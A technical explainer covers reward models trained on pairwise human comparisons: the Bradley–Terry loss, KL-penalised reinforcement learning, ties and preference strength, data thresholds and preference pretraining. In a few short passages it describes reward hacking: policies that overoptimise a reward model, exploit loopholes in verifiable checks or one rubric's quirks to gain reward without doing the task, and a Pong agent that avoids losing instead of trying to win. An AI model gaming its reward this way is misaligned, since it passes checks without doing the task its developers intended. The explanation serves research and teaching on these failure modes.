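# Reward models trained on pairwise human comparisons: data volume, labeller quality and inference cost

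## What a reward model is and where it is used

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt, such as a question, and an AI system's response, and returns a score meant to predict how much people would like that response. Developers train it on comparisons in which a person, the labeller, reads a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. The pick is called the *chosen* response and the other the *rejected* response. After training, the network can score millions of responses without a labeller, and developers use the scores to train another model or to select among its outputs. Using the scores for training is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

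The model that writes the responses is called the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and reward. A policy is whatever turns a situation into an action. A chess program's policy turns a position into a move, and a language model turns the text so far into the next *token*, which is a word or a piece of one ("labeller" might split into "label" and "ler").

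The policy and the reward model are both large networks, and their size is measured in *parameters*, the numbers that training adjusts. The line y = ax + b has two parameters, a and b. Language models have from about a billion to more than a trillion. Running a network once from input to output is called a *forward pass*. A policy in its plainest form needs one forward pass for each token it writes, so a 200-token answer takes about 200 passes, one after another. The classic type of reward model, called a scalar reward model, reads the finished answer in one pass and outputs a single number.

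### Why people compare

For many tasks, people can recognise a good result but cannot define it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. It is not clear how to write a reward formula for this task using the robot's sensor readings. A rough formula is risky because the robot may score well on it without doing what the person wanted. Demonstrations help only with tasks a person can perform, which excludes, for example, controlling a many-jointed body quite unlike a human one. Having a person reward all of the behaviour directly is also impractical, since reinforcement learning may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. The researchers instead had people judge a small sample of the behaviour and trained a network to predict how they would judge the rest.

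The same reasoning applies to text. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, Lambert says RLHF succeeds in large part because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

Labellers could give marks out of ten instead of comparing pairs, but Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent absolute scores. A comparison needs no common scale, so it doesn't matter if one labeller's seven is another's five. They also ran an experiment in which a program that knew the true reward replaced the labellers, and the network learned either from exact reward totals or from comparisons based on those totals. On simulated robots, the comparisons worked much better even though the totals hold more information, probably because rewards varied greatly in size, which made the exact numbers hard to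 fit. The advantage depends on the task, since neither kind of label was consistently better on Atari video games, where the experimenters had cut rewards down to little more than their sign.

A comparison shows only that the chosen response is better than the other one, and as Lambert points out, both may be wrong. Some labelling interfaces also ask how strong the preference is, for example on an eight-step scale, but developers commonly discard the strength before training and keep only which response was chosen.

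### The training loop

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) set out the loop for language models in a form that later work largely kept. The prompts were Reddit posts and the responses were summaries of fewer than 48 tokens. The initial policy was a language model trained first to predict text in general and then on summaries written by people, so it could already summarize passably.

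In the first step of the loop, the team sampled summaries of each post from several sources, including the current policy, the initial policy and the original human-written summaries. Labellers then picked the better summary from each pair they were shown. The team released a dataset of 64,832 such comparisons.

The team then built the reward model by adding a new output layer, which returns one number, to their summarising model. Starting from a language model reduces the number of comparisons needed, because the model has already learned to process language and only has to learn what people prefer. Training adjusts the parameters so that the chosen summary scores above the rejected one. Developers usually check a reward model by measuring its *held-out accuracy*, the share of comparisons kept out of training for which it scores the chosen response higher. If a developer sets aside 1,000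 comparisons and the reward model orders 700 of them as the labellers did, its held-out accuracy is 70%, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

The scores can then improve the policy's responses in two ways. The simpler is *best-of-N*, which samples N responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. If four responses score 0.3, 1.1, −0.4 and 0.8, the user gets the second. This leaves the policy unchanged but requires generating and scoring N responses for each one kept.

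Reinforcement learning changes the policy's parameters instead. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores the whole of it, and an algorithm makes the tokens of high-scoring responses more likely in future. Stiennon and colleagues used an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO), and they did not feed it the bare score. The reward for a response y to a prompt x was

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

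Here r is the reward model's score, π(y|x) and π₀(y|x) are the probabilities that the current policy and the starting policy write y, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a response scores 2.0, β is 0.05, and the response has become twenty times as likely as it was at the start. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, so the penalty is about 0.05 × 3 = 0.15 and the policy's reward is about 2.0 − 0.15 = 1.85.

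The average of that logarithm over the policy's own responses is the *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler), which measures how far the optimised policy has moved from the policy it started as. For example, if a policy answers a question "yes" or "no" half the time each, and after training answers "yes" 90% of the time, the KL divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. It would be zero if nothing had changed. Over a long response, the contributions of the tokens add up. In Stiennon and colleagues' work, the penalty discouraged the policy from collapsing onto a narrow set of outputs and kept its summaries close to the sort that the reward model had seen in training. The scores become unreliable for very different summaries, and optimising for higher scores can then leave true quality flat or make it worse, a failure known as overoptimisation.

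The developers then collect more comparisons, using samples from the new policy. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the learned reward captured only part of the true one, because labels on early, clumsy play gave no information about later play. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points without trying to win any, so the same rally repeated endlessly. Lambert describes the same need for language models, where the best comparisons use outputs from the model being trained or a close relative of it, though he adds that the evidence for this is not well documented. In practice, developers have not always repeated the three steps exactly. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, changed their collection and training procedures as labels accumulated.

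### From simulated robots to chat assistants

The 2017 experiments were small by later standards. Contractors watched pairs of video clips one or two seconds long and typically took three to five seconds to choose between them. With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning, which had access to the true reward, on eight simulated robotics tasks. With 5,500 comparisons, agents learned a good deal on most of seven Atari games but failed to get past the first level of Qbert. A simulated one-legged robot also learned to do a backflip, for which no reward formula existed, from 900 comparisons that took a person less than an hour. Christiano and colleagues estimated that an Atari run cost about $25 in computing and about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage.

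Reward models were applied to summarisation in 2020. Labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained with a reward model to the human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times larger that had learned only from examples. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the same method to a wide range of instructions, most of them submitted by OpenAI customers. Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors, who ranked several responses to each of some 33,000 prompts. Labellers preferred the outputs of the smallest resulting InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. ChatGPT, released later that year, grew out of this work. Ouyang and colleagues cautioned that their models had learned the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly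 their labellers and researchers, rather than broader human values.

### Beside checkable rewards and rubrics

Learned reward models are no longer the only source of reward in training. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) distinguishes three current sources. The first is human feedback. The second is the *verifiable reward*, where a program checks the result, for example by comparing a mathematical answer with a known solution or running code against a set of tests. The third is the *rubric*, a list of explicit criteria that a language model marks separately before the marks are combined into a number. The criteria for a contract summary might include naming both parties and giving the end date. Rubrics extend training to tasks that have no single right answer, but the quality of the reward is limited by the quality of the model that does the marking.

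When a program can check the work, there is little reason to train a network to predict the result, and developers now mostly use the program. But *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) warns that a policy can exploit loopholes in such checks to get the reward without solving the task.

The large laboratories still use a learned judge for everything a program cannot check, though its form has changed. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes rule-based rewards for reasoning and agentic tasks with verifiable solutions, and *generative reward models* for general tasks. A generative reward model is a language model that writes an assessment before it gives a score or verdict. Moonshot's versions assess qualities such as helpfulness, relevance and the right level of detail, using several alternative rubrics so that the policy cannot raise its reward by exploiting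 the quirks of one.

In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek, another Chinese laboratory, drops the scalar reward model for hard-to-verify tasks, along with the extensive human labelling that such a model needs. The policy itself acts as the generative reward model, guided by rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its writing. DeepSeek reports better performance with only a minimal set of varied human annotations.

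NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a separate stage of reinforcement learning from human feedback. NVIDIA chose a generative reward model for this stage, on the ground that such models generalise better than the older scalar kind. The reward model still learns from human comparisons, which come from NVIDIA's own HelpSteer3 collection and from votes on Arena, a public site where visitors compare the answers of two models. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a single stage of training with "verifiable" rewards that covers chat and safety as well as mathematics and code, although the term fits chat loosely because a conversation has no answer key. The team also used best-of-N to prepare chat data, sampling several answers to each prompt from another company's model and using a generative reward model to pick the one to train on.

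Human comparisons therefore cover a smaller part of training than they did in 2022, and each one may matter more. It is hard for outsiders to tell how much smaller that part is. Lambert notes that nobody has published the mix of human and AI-generated preferences used to train the latest models, and that as of 2026 no open model has come with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

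Developers who rely on comparisons face three limits. The first is the number of comparisons they can afford. The labour in 2017 cost $36, while Lambert's example of a smaller contract with a data company costs about $500,000, so it matters how much a reward model can learn from a few thousand comparisons and how much the next few thousand would add. The second is the quality of the labels. People make mistakes, disagree with one another, and share tastes, such as a liking for long answers, that a reward model will learn as readily as anything else. The third is the compute needed for scoring. Stiennon and colleagues made their reward model as large as their policy, and where the policy is its own judge, as in *DeepSeek-V4*, the two are necessarily the same size. Every response that the policy writes in training must then be processed by a network as big as the one that wrote it.

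## How comparisons become a score

### From two scores to a loss

A language model turns its input text into a long list of numbers, called a *representation*, and its output layer turns the representation into a probability for every possible next token. In a reward model, the new layer that returns a single number takes the place of this output layer. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, write the standard form as

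r(x, y) = w · h(x, y) + b

Here h(x, y) is the representation of a prompt x followed by a response y, w holds one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant. The representation often comes from the end-of-text token (Lambert, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). By that point the network has processed the whole response.

Ouyang and colleagues started InstructGPT's reward model from a GPT-3 model that they had trained further on public language datasets. They got similar results when they started from plain GPT-3 or from the model they had trained on demonstrations. The choice of model family can matter much more. According to *RewardBench 2* (2025), which introduced a test set for reward models, those built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model did better on mathematics than those built on 70-billion-parameter Llama models.

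Labellers record only which response they prefer, so there is no correct score to train the network on. Training needs a rule that links two scores to the probability of a choice, and the usual rule is the *Bradley–Terry model*. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952, and the Elo ratings of chess players rest on the same formula. It gives each item a positive strength p and assumes that

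P(A beats B) = p_A / (p_A + p_B)

An item of strength 3 therefore beats an item of strength 1 three times in four. A network's output can be negative, so reward modelling sets p = e^r, where r is the score. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(r_A) then gives

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, so the difference between two scores is the logarithm of the odds that a labeller prefers the first response.

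Training looks for the parameters that make the recorded labels most probable. If the comparisons are independent, the probability of the whole dataset is the product of the probabilities of its labels. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns the search for a maximum into a search for a minimum. Each comparison then contributes

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

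Suppose the reward model gives the chosen response 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The margin is 0.8, the predicted probability of the labeller's choice is σ(0.8) = 0.69, and the loss is −log 0.69 = 0.37. If the scores were equal, the predicted probability would be 0.5 and the loss would be −log 0.5 = 0.693. The table gives the same quantities for other margins, and a measure of how strongly each comparison changes the scores.

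| Margin | Predicted probability of the recorded label | Loss | Pull on the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| −2 | 0.12 | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| −5 | 0.007 | 5.01 | 0.99 |

### Which comparisons pull hardest

Training uses the gradient, the set of derivatives of the loss, to change the parameters in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. The derivative with respect to the margin is σ(margin) − 1, which is always negative, so every comparison raises the chosen score relative to the rejected one. The size of this derivative, called "pull" in the table, is one minus the probability that the model gave to the recorded label.

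A pair that the reward model ranks wrongly by 2 points pulls with a strength of 0.88, nearly three times the 0.31 of the pair in the example. This strong pull is useful when the reward model is wrong, but the formula gives the same pull when the labeller is wrong. If the model has correctly scored A 2 points above B and a labeller clicks on B by accident, that label pulls with 0.88 in the wrong direction, while a correct label would pull with only 0.12. As the reward model improves, a larger share of the remaining large pulls comes from mislabelled pairs.

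Correct labels can still outweigh wrong ones if there are enough of them. Suppose 88 out of 100 labellers prefer A. At a margin of 2, each of their labels pulls A's score up with a force of 0.12, and each of the other 12 pulls it down with a force of 0.88. Both sides total about 10.6, so the scores stay where they are, and the predicted probability matches the share of labellers who chose A. Most datasets have only one label for each pair, however, so the balance has to come from similar pairs elsewhere in the data, and it fails if the network can learn each pair separately.

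The size of a training step depends on more than the margin. Xie and colleagues point out that the full gradient is the pull multiplied by the gradient of r_chosen − r_rejected, which tends to be small when the two responses have similar representations. For the final-layer weights w, the step is exactly proportional to the distance between the representations. A refusal and a compliant answer to a harmful request have representations that are far apart, so they produce a large step. Two programs that differ by one fatal bug have similar representations and produce a small step, even if the model is equally wrong about both pairs. On the first version of RewardBench, the reasoning pairs had the closest representations and the weakest gradients.

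Their remedy divides each pair's loss by the distance between the representations of its two responses, relative to a running average. They tested it on models of 2 and 3 billion parameters, each trained on 80,000 comparisons, and report gains of over 5% on the reasoning pairs. The correction relies on accurate labels for close pairs, because it would also give more weight to any guesses labellers made between nearly identical responses.

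### Scores have no fixed zero

Adding 10 to both scores in a comparison doesn't change the margin between them, so the probability, loss and gradient stay the same. The labels therefore determine scores only up to an added constant (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026, *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*). Because labellers compare responses to the same prompt, this constant can differ from prompt to prompt.

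When labellers compare only responses to the same prompt, their labels give no basis for comparing scores across prompts. Suppose a reward model gives 3.0 to a poem written for one prompt and 1.0 to a spreadsheet formula written for another. A second model that scored every response to the poetry prompt 4 points lower would fit the labels equally well, but it would give the poem −1.0, below the formula. *ResponseRank* (2025) extends this to whole types of task. If labellers compare code only with other code, the labels give no basis for comparing a program's score with an essay's. The model still scores both, and similar responses tend to get similar scores because the same weights produce them all. Such comparisons may therefore contain some information, but labellers have never checked them.

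Scores for different prompts therefore can't be compared directly. A developer who keeps every response scoring above 2 may be selecting prompts with a high constant rather than good responses. An average score of 1.5 on medical questions and 0.9 on legal ones does not show that the policy is better at medicine. Best-of-N is safe because it compares responses to the same prompt. Comparing two policies on the same set of prompts is also safe because the constants cancel.

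Reinforcement learning is also safe in principle. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the policy that maximises the reward minus the KL penalty. In the notation of the training loop above, it is

π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)

Adding a constant to every score for a prompt multiplies the right-hand side by the same factor for every response, and this factor cancels when the probabilities are scaled to add up to one. For convenience, Ouyang and colleagues still shifted all scores before reinforcement learning so that the demonstrations written by labellers had an average score of 0. Because the shift is the same for every prompt, it does not make scores comparable between prompts.

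Unlike the position of zero, the size of a point is meaningful. Each extra point of difference between two responses' scores multiplies by e (about 2.7) the predicted odds that a labeller prefers the higher-scoring one. Doubling every score would therefore change the predictions and, for a given β, move the policy further from its starting point.

### Rankings, and how often to reuse them

InstructGPT's labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, which is faster than judging pairs one at a time. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, so four responses give 6 and nine give 36. At those rates, 33,000 rankings would yield between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons, minus any ties.

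Ranking nine responses produces 36 pairwise comparisons, but these provide less evidence than 36 independent comparisons would. A labeller who puts A above B and B above C has already settled the order of A and C. Nine responses can be ordered in 362,880 ways, far fewer than the roughly 69 billion possible outcomes of 36 separate choices. Misreading one response can also affect up to eight of the comparisons.

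Ouyang and colleagues found that when they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, a single pass was enough for the reward model to *overfit*, or learn details of the training data that did not carry over to new comparisons. Each response could appear in up to eight separate training steps, which had much the same effect as several passes through the data. They solved the problem by putting all the pairs from one ranking into the same step and dividing their total loss by the number of pairs. This gave much better accuracy and loss on held-out comparisons. It also reduced computation, because the network processed each response only once.

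Even with this arrangement, they trained for only one *epoch*, or full pass over the data, because further epochs quickly increased the held-out loss. The shape of the loss helps to explain why. With one label on a pair, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows and never reaches a minimum. A network with billions of parameters can memorise which response was chosen, then keep lowering the training loss by widening the margin. On new comparisons, some of the wide margins will favour the wrong response, and a margin of −5 gives about seven times the loss of a coin flip.

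Later teams have had mixed results with training for more than one epoch. *Command A* (2025), a report on Cohere's language model, describes a catastrophic collapse in the reward model's performance during a second epoch and attributes it to memorisation. Cohere made one pass over about 4 million lower-quality comparisons, then trained on about 350,000 better ones. *A Long Way to Go* (2023), a study of length bias in RLHF, reports no significant fall in held-out accuracy even after five epochs, though the study normally used one or two. Eight of the eighteen best reward models that the *RewardBench 2* team trained and listed had gone through two epochs.

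Some of this disagreement may come from the choice of measure. If the margin on a held-out pair goes from −1 to −5, accuracy does not change, because the model already ranked the pair incorrectly, but the loss rises from 1.3 to 5.0. A reward model can therefore become badly overconfident while its accuracy holds steady. This matters less for best-of-N, which uses only the order of the scores, than for reinforcement learning, which uses their size. Neither the number of epochs nor the size of the dataset determines in advance when to stop training, so the practical course is to monitor accuracy and loss on held-out comparisons and stop when they get worse.

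### Ties and strength of preference

Labellers often have more to report than which of two responses they prefer, since the two may be equally good or one may be far better. In *Lecture 8* of an online course, Lambert shows how the scale's design affects what labellers can record. A five-point scale can have "about the same" in the middle, while the eight-point scale used for early versions of Anthropic's Claude has no midpoint, so labellers must favour one response.

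InstructGPT's interface encouraged labellers to mark ties, but the team dropped the tied pairs before training. This discards useful evidence, since a tie indicates that the two scores should be close. One simple way to keep it is a *soft label*, which replaces the recorded choice with a target probability q:

loss = −q · log σ(r_A − r_B) − (1 − q) · log σ(r_B − r_A)

The loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the target probability q. *Command A* set q to 0.5 for reliable ties, which draws the two scores together, and to 0.999 for reliable preferences. With q at 0.999, the loss stops pushing the scores apart once they differ by about 6.9.

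*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) describes two extensions of the Bradley–Terry model, by Rao and Kupper in 1967 and by Davidson in 1970, that give a tie its own probability. In the Rao–Kupper version, A wins with probability σ(r_A − r_B − α), B wins with probability σ(r_B − r_A − α), and the remaining probability is that of a tie. With α = 0.5 and equal scores, each response wins 38% of the time and 24% of comparisons are ties. When the scores differ by 2 points, ties fall to 11%. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) applied a model of this kind to reward learning and reported benefits, but had no human-labelled data with ties to test it on.

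For strength of preference, developers have mostly adjusted the ordinary loss by hand. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, describe three such adjustments:

- Meta's Llama 2 team subtracted a required gap from the margin before computing the loss, for example 3 points for "significantly better" and 1 for "slightly better".
- NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 team multiplied the loss by 3, 2 or 1, so that strong preferences pulled harder.
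- Others used soft labels, such as 0.95 for the strongest preference and 0.65 for the weakest.

None of these comes with an account of how people choose a grade, so the numbers are guesses that developers must revise whenever the scale changes. Afsharrad and colleagues instead learn the boundaries between grades from the data. Their datasets have seven grades, from "significantly worse" through a tie to "significantly better", so six thresholds divide the possible score differences into seven intervals. The probability of a grade is

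P(grade between thresholds a and b) = σ(b − d) − σ(a − d)

where d is the score difference. If "slightly better" ran from 0.3 to 1.2, a difference of 0.8 would give it a probability of σ(0.4) − σ(−0.5) = 0.22. With only three grades, win, tie and loss, and thresholds at −α and α, this reduces to the Rao–Kupper model. Training fits the thresholds and the scores together, with a penalty that stops the thresholds from growing without limit.

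An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on HelpSteer2 with the method made 282 errors on RewardBench, compared with 433 when trained with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss. The average size of a wrong margin also fell, from 3.83 to 0.50. This may partly reflect a change of scale, since a model that keeps all its margins small will also be wrong by small amounts, but a change of scale would not affect the number of errors.

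The advantage over the hand-set adjustments is less consistent. The best version of the method, which uses the same thresholds in both directions, had the highest average in 7 of 12 combinations of base model, training data and benchmark. It was clearly better at predicting the grade itself, coming within one grade on 72.5% of 448 held-out comparisons. The three hand-adjusted models, with thresholds fitted to their scores afterwards, reached 48.7% at best. Strength labels thus contain information that the usual two-way label omits, although using it does not always improve the ranking.

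### When no set of scores fits

The Bradley–Terry model makes the strong assumption that the log odds of preferring one response to another equal the difference in their scores. If labellers prefer A to B 60% of the time, the score difference is 0.4. If they prefer B to C 88% of the time, it is 2.0. The difference between A and C must then be 2.4, which means labellers should prefer A to C 92% of the time, but real labellers may not. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives a general test, which adds up the log odds around any loop of comparisons, such as A to B, B to C and C back to A. Scores that fit every probability exactly exist only if the sum is zero for every loop.

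Xing also constructs a case where the failure puts the wrong response first. A is the best response, B is second and C is last. Labellers prefer A to each of the others 60% of the time and B to C 88% of the time. For example, B and C could be short answers that are easy to check against each other, and A a long proof that few labellers read to the end. A majority of labellers is right about each pair, but the best Bradley–Terry fit gives A about 0.98, B about 1.11 and C 0. It predicts that labellers prefer A to B only 47% of the time.

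At the best fit, the gradient with respect to each score is zero, which means that a response's average predicted win rate equals its average real one. A wins 60% of its comparisons on average. B wins 64%, because it beats C so heavily, and therefore gets the higher score. Halpern and colleagues prove more generally that, with unlimited data and a free choice of score for each response, the Bradley–Terry fit ranks responses by their average win rate against the other sampled responses, a voting rule known as the *Borda count*. The rule favours responses that most people find acceptable over those that some love and others hate.

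If a developer first reduces the labels for each pair to a majority vote, the ranking follows a different voting rule, the Copeland rule, which counts how many other responses each response beats. A would then come first, with two wins to B's one. This routine cleaning step can change which response the reward model prefers, even when the votes are the same.

The scores also depend on the mix of responses sampled. B leads in the example because a third of the sampled responses are C, which it beats easily. If C made up only a tenth of them, A would have the higher average. Language models tend to produce many near-copies of the same answer, so the number of copies in the sample can change the scores of other responses even if nobody's preferences change.

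Pukdee and colleagues prove that the Bradley–Terry loss equals a constant plus a multiple of the average KL divergence between the real and predicted probabilities of each choice, weighted by how often each pair occurs in the data. Training therefore moves the predictions toward the closest fit a Bradley–Terry model allows, with the most-compared pairs counting most. To check this, they generated artificial comparisons among 16 items, first from true scores and then from probabilities that no scores could produce but that had the same closest fit. As the number of comparisons rose from 128 to 131,072, the learned scores approached the same target in both cases. The average error in the predicted probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points in the first case, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 in the second, where even the closest fit differs from the real probabilities.

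The Bradley–Terry model is exactly right when the chosen and rejected responses to each prompt come independently from two sources, one good and one bad. A response's score is then the logarithm of the ratio between the good source's probability of producing it and the bad source's. If people create the chosen response by editing the rejected one, the two are not independent, so the model may fit the data poorly.

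Human votes seem to depart from the model. Xing analysed votes from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, and found larger loops in the preferences than chance would produce. One possible cause is limited attention. Another is that people weigh different qualities in different comparisons, preferring A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its clarity and C to A for its brevity.

When labellers split nearly 50–50 on a pair of responses, the two may be about equally good, or one may be much better in a way that labellers rarely notice. The Bradley–Terry model treats both cases as a small difference in score, and Xing proves that choice probabilities alone cannot distinguish them, however many there are. Telling them apart requires other evidence, such as a slower, more careful reading of the same pairs.

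When labellers split evenly between two responses, they may all be undecided, or they may form two groups with firm, opposite views. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise choices cannot reveal the mix of preferences among different types of labeller, and that identifying this mix requires rankings of at least three responses. InstructGPT's labellers ranked at least three responses at a time, but the training loss split each ranking into pairs.

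## What a few thousand comparisons can teach

The proofs about voting rules assume unlimited data, but many projects start with a few thousand comparisons. How much a reward model can learn from these depends largely on what the network could do before training on them.

### A threshold near 2,000

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on datasets of many sizes, including very small ones. Human labels would have cost too much for so many runs, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the labeller. This *gold reward model* scored both responses in each pair, and the higher-scoring one was labelled as chosen. They generated 100,000 comparisons this way and held out a tenth for testing.

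With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size barely beat chance, which would give a held-out loss of 0.69. Optimising a policy against them also did little to raise its gold score. Above 2,000, every size improved with more data, and larger models generally improved faster. But size did little to lower the threshold, and a model with 3 billion parameters needed about as many comparisons to start improving as one a thousand times smaller.

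A small dataset also means few training steps, so the models might have needed more training rather than more data. Gao and colleagues tested this by training for four epochs instead of one. Repeating the same comparisons did not change the gold score at all, while one epoch on four times as much data gave a much better result.

The figure of 2,000 may not apply in other settings. People sometimes contradict themselves, unlike the gold model, so using human labels should raise the threshold. The gold model and the models that learned from it were also all built on GPT-3, which may have made its preferences easier for them to learn than a person's. Newer base models should lower the threshold, because they already understand text better and have less to learn. In a footnote, Gao and colleagues add that the similar threshold for small and large models contradicts some of their other internal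 findings and may be an artefact of this setup.

### What pretraining has already supplied

A label records one choice between two responses, so it carries at most one bit of information. Two thousand labels carry at most 2,000 bits, or 250 bytes, which is about two sentences of plain text. That may be enough to indicate which of the things a network already recognises matter to people, and roughly how much, but it is too little to explain sarcasm, arithmetic and tax law.

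A reward model can compute its score as r = w · h + b, where h is the language model's representation of the text. In a model with 7 billion parameters, h typically holds about 4,000 numbers. Pretraining has shaped these numbers to capture whatever helps predict text, such as its topic, its tone and whether it makes sense. If h stayed fixed, training would only have to set the roughly 4,000 weights in w. Training usually adjusts the rest of the network too, but a few thousand comparisons contain too little information for it to learn many new features.

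If this account is right, the same comparisons should produce a better reward model from a better base model. *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (2025) reports held-out accuracy on rm-static, a public dataset, of 60.5% for a Pythia model with 70 million parameters, 66.8% for a Llama model with 1 billion and 68.4% for one with 3 billion. A penalty that pushes weights towards zero added about a percentage point to each figure. This gain is to be expected if preferences depend on a small share of the available features, although the paper gives results only for the penalty strength that worked best.

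Even a huge dataset does not make up for a weaker base model. The reward models in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) learned from 26 million comparisons. On one test of helpfulness and harmlessness, the version built on a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 68.8%, and the version built on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model averaged 76.2%.

An experiment in *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University, also suggests that comparisons mostly bring out abilities the base model already has. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users vote on answers. They then trained another copy only on pairs from the mathematics site. The two models' scores differed by at most 2.5 points on five general benchmarks. Votes on mathematics answers can increase the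 weight a model gives to general features such as relevance and correctness, even though they contain no information about what makes good travel advice.

The base model also determines how a reward model scores answers where the comparisons give no guidance. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had reward models score every token in their vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A reward model built on Google's Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest. One that the same developer built on Meta's Llama, using the same comparisons, scored "Freedom" highest. Across ten leading reward models, those built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher than those built on Gemma did, and words about relationships lower. The researchers found the same difference in the language models' word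 probabilities before any reward training.

Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons to see how much data it takes to remove this difference. The gap between Llama and Gemma shrank with more data and closed at roughly 100,000 comparisons, but a Qwen model still differed from both at that point. The study covers only one-word answers and small models, and training adjusted only a small set of added weights, which may have preserved more of the base model. Even so, a reward model trained on 5,000 comparisons will probably keep many of the base model's preferences on questions that the labellers never saw.

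### Practising on public votes

Developers can improve the base model before they use any of their own labels. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues added a stage called *preference model pretraining* between ordinary pretraining and training on the target comparisons. This stage used millions of pairs from public sources, including Stack Exchange answers, Reddit comments, and Wikipedia passages before and after someone reverted suspected vandalism.

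The Anthropic team then trained models of 13 million to 52 billion parameters on small sets of comparisons from the target tasks. With 500 pairs, the extra stage clearly helped models above about 1 billion parameters but did not seem to help smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, it still helped the large models, but less. The stage helped even when the public data looked nothing like the target task. But only one of the seven target datasets held human comparisons of summaries like those in Stiennon and colleagues' work. The others tested common sense and ethical judgement.

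The format of the public data also affected accuracy. When answer A had more votes than answer B, the obvious method was to train the model to score A above B. Askell and colleagues instead made two pairs from each comparison. They trained the model to score "GOOD:" followed by A above "BAD:" followed by A, and "BAD:" followed by B above "GOOD:" followed by B. The model therefore learned to judge whether a text was good or bad, without learning a full ranking. This raised accuracy on the new task by an average of 5 points with 500 pairs from that task, and 2 points with 5,000. It probably helped because a ranking learned from Reddit can be wrong for the new task, and the model then has to unlearn it. An experiment with artificial data appeared to confirm this.

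*WorldPM* repeated the idea on a larger scale, with 15 million Stack Exchange pairs and Qwen2.5 models of up to 72 billion parameters. It then trained on three target datasets of about 7,000, 100,000 and 800,000 comparisons. The table gives the 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy on four tests, without and with the extra stage. The scores are corrected for length and formatting.

| Test | 7,000 comparisons | 100,000 comparisons | 800,000 comparisons |
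|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 60.8 → 69.3 | 67.3 → 70.2 | 72.2 → 73.5 |
| Mathematics | 69.9 → 77.2 | 72.8 → 78.2 | 79.4 → 83.0 |
| Well-written but wrong answers | 83.1 → 89.8 | 87.3 → 88.1 | 87.9 → 87.5 |
| Human votes on chat answers | 64.8 → 66.7 | 65.1 → 66.9 | 68.1 → 68.9 |

On all four tests, 7,000 comparisons with preference pretraining gave better results than 100,000 without it. The three datasets differ in their prompts and labelling as well as their size, so the table does not isolate the effect of quantity. Preference pretraining also lowered a few scores. For example, the score of the 7-billion-parameter model trained on the smallest dataset fell from 58.8% to 57.3% on a test of following precise instructions.

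### Seven thousand careful comparisons

The *WorldPM* team derived the labels for that experiment's 7,000 comparisons from the helpfulness ratings in NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 dataset. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) added direct comparisons to that dataset. Labellers first rated each response from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. They then chose the better response, said whether it was slightly better, better or much better, and wrote down why. They could reject both responses as invalid but could not declare a tie, because NVIDIA wanted them to look closely at small differences.

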